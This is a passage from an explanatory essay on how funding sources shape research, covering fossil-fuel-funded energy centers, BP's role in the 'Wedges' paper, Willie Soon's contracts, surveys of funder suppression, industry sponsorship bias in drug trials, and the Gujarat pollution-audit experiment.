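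Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, compared the tone of the centers' reports with their funding. According to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*, the sample was 1,706 reports, containing more than a million sentences, that 26 centers in the US, UK and Canada published between 2009 and 2020. Three centers, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, had prominent fossil fuel donors. The other 23 depended less on such donors, or at least did not advertise them. A program called VADER used a dictionary of positive and negative terms to score each sentence that mentioned an energy source from −1 to +1.

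The three fossil-funded centers wrote more positively about gas than about renewable energy. Their tone on gas was indistinguishable from that of the American Gas Association and the American Gas Foundation, which promote gas. The other centers wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas.

The main rebuttal came from the Columbia center, which is part of the school where Almond teaches. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) pointed out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not the attitude it expresses toward gas. They made up a sentence in which people celebrate being rid of gas, and VADER scored it as very positive, at 0.735. They then asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude toward gas in the 1,556 sentences from Columbia's reports that mentioned it.

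| Attitude to gas in Columbia's sentences | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

VADER clearly exaggerated how positively Columbia's center wrote about gas, but this test covered only that center's sentences, so it is weak evidence about the gap between centers. If VADER inflates every center's score by the same amount, the gap stays the same. Even ChatGPT rated more than twice as many sentences positive as negative. Bordoff and Heal also found that about a third of the "sentences" were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers, almost 80% of which VADER had scored as positive. Removing them would lower the positive share only from 68% to about 62%.

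Their objection about subject matter is harder to answer. Columbia's center studies geopolitics and markets as well as climate, while many of the centers in the comparison group focus on sustainability. A report on Russian pipelines will describe gas differently from a report on emissions, whoever pays for it. In *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), Bordoff and Heal add that the centers with less fossil fuel funding were more favorable toward oil than the fossil-funded ones. Most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas, so if their money bought praise for their products generally, oil should have benefited too. But academic support for gas may have been more valuable to the companies because they could plausibly present gas as a climate solution.

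Almond and colleagues also found that fossil-funded centers' reports and tweets were more positive when they named their own donors. Differences in subject matter explain this pattern less easily, though some of it may be politeness, such as thanking a sponsor for supporting an event.

If the gap is real, it could have several causes. Companies may have given money to centers that already favored gas. A center with gas companies among its donors may have hired gas specialists, who wrote in good faith about what they knew. Or its researchers may have softened criticism to protect the next gift. Each of these would produce the same scores, and Almond and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause. Telling them apart would require comparing a center's reports before and after its first large oil or gas donation, or following individual researchers as their funding changed. Many centers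 publish nothing about their funders, and information on the size and timing of gifts is even scarcer. The effective sample is also smaller than a million sentences, because only three centers are in the fossil-funded group, and sentences from one center share authors, subjects and a house style.

MIT replied that funders had no chance to approve or reject its findings. In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025), Columbia's center describes the contributions it receives as general-use gifts. Even if both statements are true, the first two explanations remain possible. The third isn't fully ruled out either, since a donor can stop giving without having reviewed a report.

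### Evidence from the wider field

Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues (2024), in *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education*, searched for everything published on the subject and found 35 works, 14 academic and 21 from civil society groups. Most document that ties exist, and very few compare research from funded and unfunded groups. Hiltner and colleagues describe Almond's study as concluding that industry money had measurably biased the reports, but the study can't support a claim that strong. Their funders included the High Tide Foundation, which supports action on climate change.

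The review has better evidence on which topics researchers study than on whether their findings are biased. One study it covers examined 82 publications from industry-sponsored energy centers at Rice and Oxford and found that 74 dealt with financial markets, geopolitical disputes and security, while five dealt with renewable energy. Governments can also tilt research away from renewables. Another study found that 52% of federally funded energy and environmental scientists at the Universities of Alberta and Calgary did research related to fossil fuels, compared with 15% who worked on renewables, biofuels or efficiency. Alberta's economy depends on oil, so politicians there have their own reasons to want fossil fuel research.

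In Alberta, the coal-burning power company TransAlta paid for a study by Warren Kindzierski, a public health professor, who reported that coal plants did not harm the health of local residents. Emails released under a freedom of information request showed that TransAlta had helped to assign, review and publicize his work, and that he had asked the company for comments on drafts. TransAlta then used the study, which had not been peer reviewed, to lobby against a phase-out of coal.

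Two more recent studies still do not measure the effect of fossil fuel money on findings. *Investigating fossil-fuel industry funded climate research*, a study from Delft University of Technology, used text analysis on more than 100,000 papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that industry-funded papers focused more on carbon capture and hydrogen, both compatible with continued use of fossil fuels. This difference in topics is to be expected, since companies that want to develop a technology will pay people who work on it. Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens (2026), in *A tale of two discourses*, compared 39 policy documents from 32 British and American universities with 50 news articles, and found that the universities' rules and the public debate treat fossil fuel money very differently.

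### BP and the "Wedges" paper

A company's influence is easier to see in a 2004 paper by Robert Socolow and Stephen Pacala of Princeton, known as "Wedges," because journalists obtained related emails. "Wedges" argued that the world could stabilize carbon emissions for 50 years with existing technology. It divided the necessary cuts into equal parts and offered 15 ways to achieve one part. Three involved carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide and stores it underground. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* drew on the paper, and more than 3,000 scientific papers have cited it.

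BP paid for the research program behind it, the Carbon Mitigation Initiative. In 2026, Drilled and ProPublica reported how closely the company had followed the writing. Socolow and Pacala sent drafts to BP's climate adviser, Chris Mottershead, who at one point rewrote the paper himself. These were some of the results:

| What came from BP | What the scientists did |
|---|---|
| The word "wedges" instead of "slices" | Adopted it |
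| Moving a punchy line to the opening | Adopted it |
| A passage setting emissions in the context of economic growth | Kept it |
| Describing basic climate science as "provisional" | Refused |
| A looser timetable for cutting emissions | Refused |
| Putting BP's brand on the paper | Refused |

Pacala said that BP "tried to cross the line repeatedly," and the table supports him. BP improved the paper's presentation but failed when it tried to weaken the science. Pacala also said that he and Socolow would have made the accepted changes anyway, which no one can check. He conceded that one sentence, which described all 15 options as "already deployed at an industrial scale," was a "communications compromise" in the case of carbon capture. But he and Socolow had been enthusiastic about carbon capture before they wrote the paper, so they may have included it without BP's influence.

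BP had more influence when it chose whom to fund. In 2000, its chief scientist invited proposals on carbon capture from Princeton, MIT and Stanford, and picked the Princeton team for a grant of about $15 million over ten years. Socolow was already looking for solutions that would not sacrifice the energy value of fossil fuels. He told the reporters that "Wedges" would probably never have existed without BP's money.

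BP renewed the grant three times and gave a total of more than $56 million. According to a document for the 2016–2020 renewal, the program's job had always been to "invent a future where the fossil fuel industries have not disappeared." Jeff Greenblatt, a former researcher in Socolow's group, thought that leaving fossil fuels out of the solution would probably have ended the funding, and Socolow agreed that BP's support likely depended on his position. Socolow's acknowledgment is unusually direct evidence of funder leverage because he received the money. But he held that position sincerely, and had held it before BP arrived, so it is hard to say what the condition changed.

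The researchers deny that oil executives "significantly shaped" the paper (The Daily Princetonian, *Princeton researchers deny allegations that 2004 climate paper was ‘significantly shaped’*, 2026). The economist Richard Tol, in *Wedgies*, mocked the journalists for discovering a funder that the paper's acknowledgments had named. Tol is right that BP's money was no secret, and the acknowledgments also thanked Mottershead by name, but readers would not have guessed from them that he had rewritten a draft or that Pacala had offered to make him a co-author. Princeton's partnership with BP ended in 2025. Pacala said that BP was no longer ahead of other oil companies on climate and that their priorities had diverged (Opperman, *Princeton’s Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership*, 2025).

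### Willie Soon's contracts

Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argues that changes in the sun explain much of recent warming. In February 2015, Greenpeace and the Climate Investigations Center released contracts and letters about his funding, which Greenpeace had requested from the Smithsonian in 2009. He had received more than $1.2 million from the energy industry. The Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, reports that about $409,000 came from Southern Company, a large power company that burned a lot of coal. Inside Climate News' *Documents Reveal Fossil Fuel Fingerprints on Contrarian Climate Research* reports that Soon called his papers "deliverables" in his correspondence with funders.

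The agreements gave Southern the right to see Soon's papers before publication and suggest changes. They also barred the Smithsonian from naming Southern in any publication "without the express written consent" of the company. Many journals require authors to declare who paid for their work, so a researcher under these agreements needed Southern's permission to comply. Inside Climate News counted 11 papers in which Soon failed to disclose his funding, a figure the Union of Concerned Scientists cites.

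The Smithsonian was also involved in negotiating this. The Climate Investigations Center's *Willie Soon Harvard Smithsonian Documents Reveal Southern Company Scandal* lists the Smithsonian's 2008 and 2010 contracts with Southern, along with a letter to the company from Charles Alcock, the astrophysics center's director. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Alcock told the New York Times after the disclosure that the secrecy provision "was a mistake" and that the astrophysics center would not accept similar wording again. Inside Climate News' *A Weak Link to Harvard-Smithsonian Gave Star Power to Climate Contrarian* reports that the astrophysics center opened an internal investigation and the Smithsonian began reviewing its ethics and disclosure policies. By June, several journals had questioned Soon, and the *Journal of Climate* had amended a 2009 article to name his energy industry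 funder, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Soon said that money had never motivated him to write a paper and that he had never hidden a grant.

The documents are much stronger evidence of concealment than of Southern changing Soon's conclusions. Soon had challenged mainstream accounts of warming in a widely criticized 2003 paper, three years before Southern began to pay him. The company could pick a scientist who already agreed with it, as the cigarette companies' lawyers had done with Henry Rothschild. In *The Soon fallacy*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2015) separated the question of whether Soon had broken disclosure rules from whether his science was any good. Other scientists had rejected his work on its merits without knowing who paid for it.

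### Berkeley Earth

The Berkeley Earth project also took money linked to fossil fuels but reached the opposite conclusion. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2010 because he doubted the standard records of global temperature. Skeptics had argued that growing cities, badly placed thermometers and selective use of data had exaggerated the warming. A foundation controlled by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil, gave $150,000, about a quarter of the project's initial budget. The rest came from several other donors, including a federal laboratory and a fund created by Bill Gates.

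In October 2011, Muller's team reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, very close to the figure in the records he had questioned. Urban growth and poor-quality weather stations had almost no effect on the result. The next year, he wrote in the New York Times that he was a "converted skeptic" and that humans were responsible for almost all the warming.

The project had announced that its funders would have no say in how it did the research or what it published. It named its donors and the amounts they gave, and put its data and code online. Muller had also told a congressional committee in March 2011 that the early results matched the existing records, so it would have been difficult to drop the study quietly.

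The comparison with Soon suggests that the result depended more on Muller than on these rules. Nothing in the reported terms of Soon's contracts allowed Southern to veto a paper, so he too could have published an inconvenient result. Muller's doubts were about the quality of the data, and he accepted the answer when better analysis removed them. He was also a well-known professor who could afford to lose Koch's money. The rules did more for readers, who could check the calculation without having to trust Muller or his donors.

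### The methane studies

In the 2010s, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, organized a series of studies of how much methane leaks from the US oil and gas industry. Gas companies gave researchers access to their sites and helped pay for some of the studies. EDF required that academic scientists lead the work, use more than one method where possible, consult independent experts, make the data public and publish in peer-reviewed journals.

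The first major study, by David Allen of the University of Texas and colleagues in 2013, measured emissions at 190 production sites belonging to nine companies that had helped pay for it. Total emissions from production were close to the official estimate, which was good news for the industry. Critics objected that the companies had volunteered and might be cleaner than average. Touché Howard, an engineer who had helped develop the measuring technology, later argued that a faulty device had missed large leaks, which Allen's team disputed.

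Later studies also measured methane from the air and from public roads downwind, which did not require a company's permission. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez of EDF and colleagues combined the evidence in *Science* and estimated that the industry leaked 13 million metric tons of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of US gas production. That was about 60% more than the Environmental Protection Agency's figure. The agency's method adds up typical emissions from each type of equipment, so it tends to miss the large leaks when something goes wrong.

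The rules seem to explain part of the outcome here. If EDF had only measured equipment at cooperative companies, its figure would have been close to the official one. It found the difference by using several methods, including aircraft measurements that the companies could not control. The interests of the people involved also mattered. EDF was campaigning for limits on methane, so the high estimate helped EDF and hurt the companies. Philanthropic donors, not gas companies, also paid for the 2018 synthesis. The 2013 result is therefore better evidence of EDF's independence, because EDF published and defended a figure that other environmental groups attacked as too low.

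### What climate foundations pay for

Donors who want climate action can also narrow what gets studied. Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher at Northeastern University, reviewed 2,502 grants worth $556.7 million that 19 large US foundations made between 2011 and 2015. He wanted to know how the donors had responded after Congress failed to pass a national cap on carbon emissions in 2010. The foundations spent heavily on promoting renewable energy and efficiency, on communication and mobilizing the public, and on opposing fossil fuels. Very little went to carbon capture. No grants promoted nuclear power, and $175,000 went to opposing it on grounds of cost and safety.

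Most of this money paid for advocacy, policy work and communication, so Nisbet's figures do not show that foundations changed any scientific result. They do suggest which policy questions would have been easy to fund. Among these 19 foundations, an analyst would have had several places to apply for money to study how to speed up solar adoption, but few for a study comparing the cost of a power grid with and without nuclear plants.

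The foundations had defensible reasons for these choices. Nuclear plants were expensive and slow to build in the United States, the price of solar power was falling quickly, and the federal government spent far more on nuclear and carbon capture research than these donors could have. But if oil companies fund carbon capture research and foundations don't, many of the experts on whether it works will have oil industry funding. Readers who distrust that funding may then have trouble finding an independent opinion, just as the tobacco boycott made harm reduction research harder to judge.

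### The Bezos Earth Fund and carbon credits

Nisbet's data stop before 2020, when Amazon founder Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature through the Bezos Earth Fund. The fund gave an $18 million grant to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether companies' plans to cut emissions are consistent with international climate goals. SBTi sets standards and is not a research institute, but it promises to base those standards on scientific evidence, so a funder that influenced them could override that evidence.

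The dispute concerned "scope 3" emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and from customers using its products. These are often most of a company's emissions and the hardest to cut. SBTi generally did not let companies count carbon credits toward their targets. A company that buys a credit pays someone else to reduce emissions, for example by protecting a forest, and critics say many of those reductions never happen.

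On April 9, 2024, the trustees of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) announced that they intended to let companies use carbon credits against their scope 3 emissions. Staff wrote in a letter that the board had not consulted them or the initiative's scientific advisers, and they called for the resignation of the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the trustees who had backed the plan. Critics suspected that the Bezos Earth Fund had influenced the decision. The fund had supported the expansion of carbon markets, including a plan with the US State Department to sell credits for closing coal plants, and the Financial Times reported that it had convened a meeting on credits in London the month before the announcement.

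The trustees said credits, with proper safeguards and evidence, could become another tool for cutting emissions that companies struggle to reach. The fund said SBTi made its own decisions. Many people with no ties to Bezos also thought credits could raise badly needed money for poor countries. No public document shows that the fund asked for the change, but the board would not have needed a request if it already knew its major donor's views.

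Within days, SBTi said that its rules had not changed and that any new rule would go through research, public consultation and a vote by its technical council. Amaral announced in July that he was leaving for personal reasons. At the end of that month, SBTi published an evidence review, which found that various types of carbon credit had failed to deliver the promised reductions. SBTi's first draft of a new corporate standard, published in March 2025, did not let companies use credits instead of cutting scope 3 emissions.

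The Bezos Earth Fund had by then stopped paying. When the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the funding had ended, both organizations said that a three-year grant had expired on schedule. The dispute may have played no part in that decision. But when a grant runs out after an inconvenient result, other grantees can't tell whether the donor was displeased or had always planned to leave, and they have to judge for themselves.

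## How often do funders block or delay unwelcome results?

The disputes over BP, Southern Company and the Bezos Earth Fund became public because someone leaked a document, requested one or complained. Such cases cannot show how often funders interfere, since they exclude interference that never becomes public. Researchers have tried to measure this by surveying scientists about their experiences and by checking whether published results favor the funder. At first sight, governments look worst in the surveys and companies in the comparisons of results.

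### A survey that started from published trials

*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) examined trials of programs to change health behavior, such as diet, exercise, smoking, drinking and sexual health. The researchers found 208 eligible trials in reviews by Cochrane, an international network that summarizes medical evidence. They asked one author from each trial whether the trial's funder had done any of seven things, and received 104 responses.

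| What the funder did | Respondents reporting it |
|---|---|
| Was reluctant to publish because the results were unfavorable | 9 |
| Asked the team to alter its conclusions | 6 |
| Delayed reporting until a better time, such as after an election | 5 |
| Tried to discredit members of the team | 4 |
| Asked the team to leave out unfavorable findings | 3 |
| Discouraged the team from presenting results to interested groups | 3 |
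| Demanded changes to methods or analysis that suited its interests | 2 |

Of the 98 people who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one suppression event, counting anyone who answered "a little." McCrabb and colleagues did not ask what form a funder's reluctance took, so an official who complained counts the same as one who threatened to refuse permission.

Half the authors did not respond, and their experiences may have been different. If none of them had met any interference, the rate would be 18 out of 208, or 9%. If all of them had, it would be 122 out of 208, or 59%. Neither extreme is likely, but it is hard to say whether the reported 18% is too high or too low. Authors with a grievance have more reason to respond, while those who still depend on the funder have less. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is too low, partly because their sample could not include trials that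 funders had kept from being published.

### Do companies and foundations interfere less?

The rate was highest, at 28%, for trials funded by government bodies whose main job is not research, such as health departments and local councils. For dedicated research agencies, it was 19%. The difference could easily be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 2.22, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 12.10). Respondents funded only by industry or only by philanthropy reported no events.

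These numbers are much too small to support the suggestion in Times Higher Education's *Government funders ‘suppressing health research’* (2021) that government agencies are "far more inclined" to bury findings than companies or philanthropies are. Judging from the published counts and percentages, only about six respondents had purely industry or purely philanthropic funding. If each of them had the same 18% chance of reporting an event as everyone else, there would be about a 30% chance (0.82⁶) that none of the six reported one. The zero for foundations alone is based on even fewer people.

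The survey's sample would not have included a company or foundation that had buried a trial, and a grantee who hoped for renewal might have kept quiet even in a confidential survey. McCrabb told Times Higher Education that she had expected more reports from industry-funded researchers, and that companies might use kinds of suppression the survey did not cover.

An older survey did find pressure from companies. In 2005, Patricia Tereskerz of the University of Virginia and her colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,479 researchers at American medical and nursing schools, and 703 replied. Of about 230 whose trials had industry funding, 30 said a sponsor had asked them to delay publication and nine said one had asked them to withhold results, according to Science News' *Industry attempts to influence medical care*. The questionnaire did not cover whether they had complied.

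Researchers who depended more on industry money were more likely to report such requests. Among those who considered industry money especially crucial, 28% had been asked to withhold, delay or hide a result or make it look better, or knew someone who had. This fits the idea that funders have more leverage over researchers who depend on them more, although the groups were small. Eric Campbell of Harvard, who has also studied industry ties, pointed out that nobody knew how often other funders, such as patient groups, made similar requests.

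### Three surveys about governments

McCrabb and colleagues described their 18% as similar to the findings of earlier surveys in Australia and Canada, though the percentages measure different things. *An end to suppressing public health information* (Holman, 2008) summarizes a survey of Australian public health academics that Holman co-authored. *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences* (Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of Australian ecologists. The Canadian figures come from *The Big Chill* (2013), a report by PIPSC, a union that represents federal scientists.

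| Survey | People | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCrabb and colleagues | 98 | Interference by the funder of one trial | 18% |
| Holman | 302 | Government suppression of their own research over about five and a half years | 21% |
| Driscoll and colleagues | 220 | Undue changes to their work by an employer | 34% in government, 30% in industry, 5% in universities |
| PIPSC | 4,069 | Requests, often or sometimes, to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% |

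The 2006 survey of public health academics is the most similar to McCrabb's. The governments involved had usually commissioned the research or controlled the data it needed. In 48% of cases, the researchers believed officials had objected because the work exposed failings in health services. Officials got what they wanted in 87% of cases, though respondents may be less likely to remember a failed attempt or to call it suppression.

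The two results are harder to reconcile than they look, because one covers a single trial and the other covers years of work. If researchers each completed four projects in that period, and each project had an independent 18% chance of interference, 55% of researchers would report at least one event, not 21%. Perhaps the Australians defined suppression more strictly, or the same few researchers experienced interference repeatedly.

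The ecologists answered questions about their employers, who are often not their funders. They volunteered after seeing advertisements from a professional society, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that the survey's percentages do not apply to ecologists in general. Its "industry" group included nongovernmental organizations. One university respondent did describe something close to funder leverage, though the funder did not need to object. The respondent had proposed an article about the impacts of mining, and the university "didn't like the idea" because a mining company gave it money.

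The union ran the Canadian survey in June 2013, not in 2015 as McCrabb and colleagues report. It invited 15,398 scientists, and 26% took part. The 24% figure includes requests from businesses, advocacy groups and other departments. The figure was 19% for supervisors and political appointees alone. A quarter of respondents answered "not applicable," and excluding them would raise the 24% to about 32%. Managers or public relations staff had stopped 37% of respondents from answering a question from the press or public in the previous five years, according to the respondents themselves. These scientists worked for the government, so the survey is better evidence about how departments control their staff than about how funders treat outside researchers.

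### How a department delays a report

In Britain, Sedley examined nine cases in which government departments had reportedly held back or censored research. In early 2013, the environment department asked a team led by the University of Warwick to review the evidence on food banks. A steering committee with members from three departments approved the report in June. The next month, a welfare minister, Lord Freud, argued that people were using food banks more because there were more of them, and rejected any link with the government's benefit changes. The report contradicted him, but it did not appear until February 2014.

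The department said the report had to go through review and quality checks. The researchers said the first peer review had been positive and that officials raised concerns about the effect on policy only afterward. Nobody refused to publish the report, and each further check could look reasonable on its own, but in the meantime the public had no way to test the minister's claim.

The timing of announcements also gave officials a reason to delay reports. Fiona Fox, who ran the Science Media Centre, a press office for British science, said that no report could come out without a slot on "the Grid," the schedule the prime minister's advisers use to manage government announcements. She said a 200-page report on mental health was late because two pages linking the recession to depression clashed with a speech on the economy.

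Researchers sometimes agree to a delay in advance. The UK government asked a team at the University of Sheffield to model a minimum price for alcohol. The team's March 2013 draft estimated that, after ten years, a price of 45p per unit would prevent about 625 deaths a year, compared with 15 for a ban on selling alcohol below cost. The study came out in July, on the day the government rejected the minimum price and chose the ban. McCrabb and colleagues cite this as a deliberate delay by the Department of Health. But the Sheffield researchers said that the government had not barred them from publishing and that they had agreed from the outset to wait for its announcement. If a survey had asked them about pressure from funders, they could truthfully have reported none, even though their results came out too late to inform the debate.

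Sedley found no recent evidence that departments had suppressed research indefinitely. Lord Young of Cookham quoted that finding in the House of Lords to defend the government (Hansard, *Government-commissioned Research Debate*, 2017). The finding offers limited reassurance because ten departments had told the inquiry that identifying the research they had carried out or commissioned would take too much time and money. Without a list of its studies, a department cannot show that it has published them. Sedley called the missing studies "ghost research", which only the officials who ordered it know about and which disappears when they change jobs.

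In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, written for the Institute for Government, Jill Rutter argued that studies go missing mainly because of disorder. That is probably true of most missing studies, and Sedley thought that most outside research came out without undue delay. But disorder also makes it easy for an official to lose an awkward report on purpose.

### What published results show about industry

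Comparisons of published results do not depend on what researchers remember or dare to report. The largest body of evidence is on drugs and medical devices. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) includes 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the industry studies would. A summary of the review in the National Academies workshop proceedings mistakenly gives the first figure as "about 30 times" more likely instead of about 30%.

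Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They found no clear difference in reported harms, but only four papers covered them. Conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies, which suggests that some of the favorable slant comes from how authors write up their findings.

The usual checks on trial quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and whether too many dropped out, did not explain the gap. Industry studies did as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

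A trial can pass all these checks and still make a drug look better than it is. A company might compare its new painkiller with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the cheap one they already prescribe, or give patients too little of the rival drug. The checks miss these tricks because they assess whether a trial answered its question properly, not whether the company chose the right question. They also can't assess unpublished trials. Bero reported that seven of 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain were never published, and that several published ones used selected outcomes or analyses.

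Favourable results in company-funded trials can also have an innocent explanation. Companies can drop weak drugs early, so the drugs that reach large trials may be better than those other funders test. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues acknowledge in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that earlier comparisons often had this kind of problem. Their database, COMFIT, is meant to reduce it by letting researchers compare trials within the same meta-analysis, a study that pools trials of similar treatments.

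A preliminary analysis for the Peer Review Congress used the largest dataset in COMFIT and found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). If trials without commercial funding found that a drug cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, commercially funded trials of similar drugs would typically find a cut of about 28%. This effect is modest but more convincing than a larger one from comparing trials of unrelated drugs.

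Recent work has not replaced the 2017 review. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still relies on its figure for conclusions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. But these were among the most cited trials in medicine, and doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a drug that works. Other researchers have made the comparison within single fields, where trials are easier to compare but there are fewer of them. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) covered 178 trials in hand surgery, and *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) covered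 trials of online treatment for insomnia.

### Why the surveys and the comparisons disagree

The disagreement about industry is smaller than it looks, because McCrabb's figure of zero is based on about six people and Tereskerz found that companies do make requests. Much of the remaining disagreement probably arises because different kinds of funders have a chance to act at different times.

A company that designs a trial, analyzes the data and chooses investigators whose methods suit it has little need to interfere with the paper later. If its own employees run the trial, there may be no outside researcher to pressure or survey. All of this can affect the published results, so a comparison of results will detect the influence but not show which step caused it. A government department that hires academics to evaluate its program may have much less control over the design. If the program fails,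 the department's best remaining option is to pressure the academics, who will remember this when surveyed.

The comparisons also don't rule out suppression by governments. Lundh and colleagues measured how much industry-funded studies differed from other studies, many of which were funded by governments. If a health ministry withholds disappointing trials, the remaining studies will look too favorable, which narrows the gap with industry and makes both the ministry and industry look better.

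### The missing evidence on foundations

Grouping funders together also hides any bias from foundations. Most of the comparison studies in the Cochrane review had government or nonprofit funders, and the pooled result does not separate them. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, also combined government and private nonprofit funders. That group contained only ten reviews, so splitting it would have left very few to analyze. A foundation's preferred result is also harder to identify than a manufacturer's.

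The surveys provide little better evidence about foundations. McCrabb's survey had a separate category for philanthropy, but only a handful of people were in it, and the Australian and Canadian surveys were not about foundations. There is therefore no usable estimate of how often foundations suppress results. The rate could be close to zero or as high as the rate for government departments.

Unwritten papers are even harder to count. Researchers can sometimes find an unpublished trial if a company or regulator kept a record of it. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a 2003 forerunner of the Cochrane review, found that industry-funded research was less likely to be published. But there is usually no record of a paper that a team decided not to write or a study that a funder decided not to support.

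Adrian Hernandez, a cardiologist at Duke University, gave an example at the National Academies workshop. He had helped to coordinate a very large drug trial that finished in 2011. It found only mild benefits, which the team published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The sponsor had not suppressed anything, but it then had little or no interest in paying for further analyses of the data. A colleague advised Hernandez to keep the data and look for other funding. A team without that option would have stopped at the first paper, and a survey of suppression would not have counted the missing analyses.

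*Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* (2026) describes the same filter at an earlier stage, where projects that do not fit funders' priorities are less likely to begin. Stricter publication rules could strengthen this filter. Jonathan Portes, an economist who gave evidence to Sedley, warned that making it harder for ministers to delay research would give them more reason not to commission independent research at all. Sedley noted that the departments with public research registers were among the most active in research, which is some evidence against this. But an inquiry into delayed reports would miss any research that ministers chose not to commission for this reason.

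## Does it help to put an independent body between payer and researcher?

A minister who can't delay an awkward study may decide not to commission one, and a company can pick researchers whose methods suit it. An independent body should make both harder, because the payer no longer chooses the projects. But having one doesn't guarantee much, since the Council for Tobacco Research had a scientific advisory board and the cigarette companies' lawyers bypassed it when they wanted to. The best evidence that a better arrangement can change what people report comes from a study of factory pollution in western India.

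### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to get an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose a client, much as a researcher who reports an inconvenient result may lose a grant.

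Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 plants chosen at random used a new system while the other 240 kept the old one. The researchers assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. After 20% of the auditors' visits, engineers from independent colleges came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots.

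In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

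Late in the second year, engineers also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that were just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but the engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

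Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, those on plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The difference across all firms was 15 points. The same firms therefore reported more violations when the plant no longer chose and paid them, so the new system didn't work by attracting more honest firms. A firm could still have sent its more careful staff to the plants in the new system, but studies of industry-funded science can rarely separate pressure from selection this clearly.

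About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations. Honest reports reduced mostly water pollution, and mostly at the worst polluters, which were likely to face the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

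### How far the result applies to research

The experiment tested its parts together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, so it's unknown how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the rechecks. The parts probably also depend on each other. A plant that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one even if the fee is fixed, and an auditor assigned at random can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the readings.

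The effect of paying for accuracy can be partly separated from the effects of the other parts, because that pay started a year later. When it began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the old system stayed flat. That comparison wasn't randomized, so another change at the same time could explain the rise. Auditors in the new system had already reported higher pollution in the first year, so the other parts seem to have had some effect without accuracy pay. But the 80% fall in false reports was measured at the end of the second year, so it includes any effect of the accuracy pay.

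More checking may not be enough without a change in who pays. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report to one of the study's funders, describes a second experiment that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. In preliminary results, the inspected plants received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. Because these inspections checked the plants and not the auditors, they are only a rough guide to what rechecking the auditors would do without changing who pays them.

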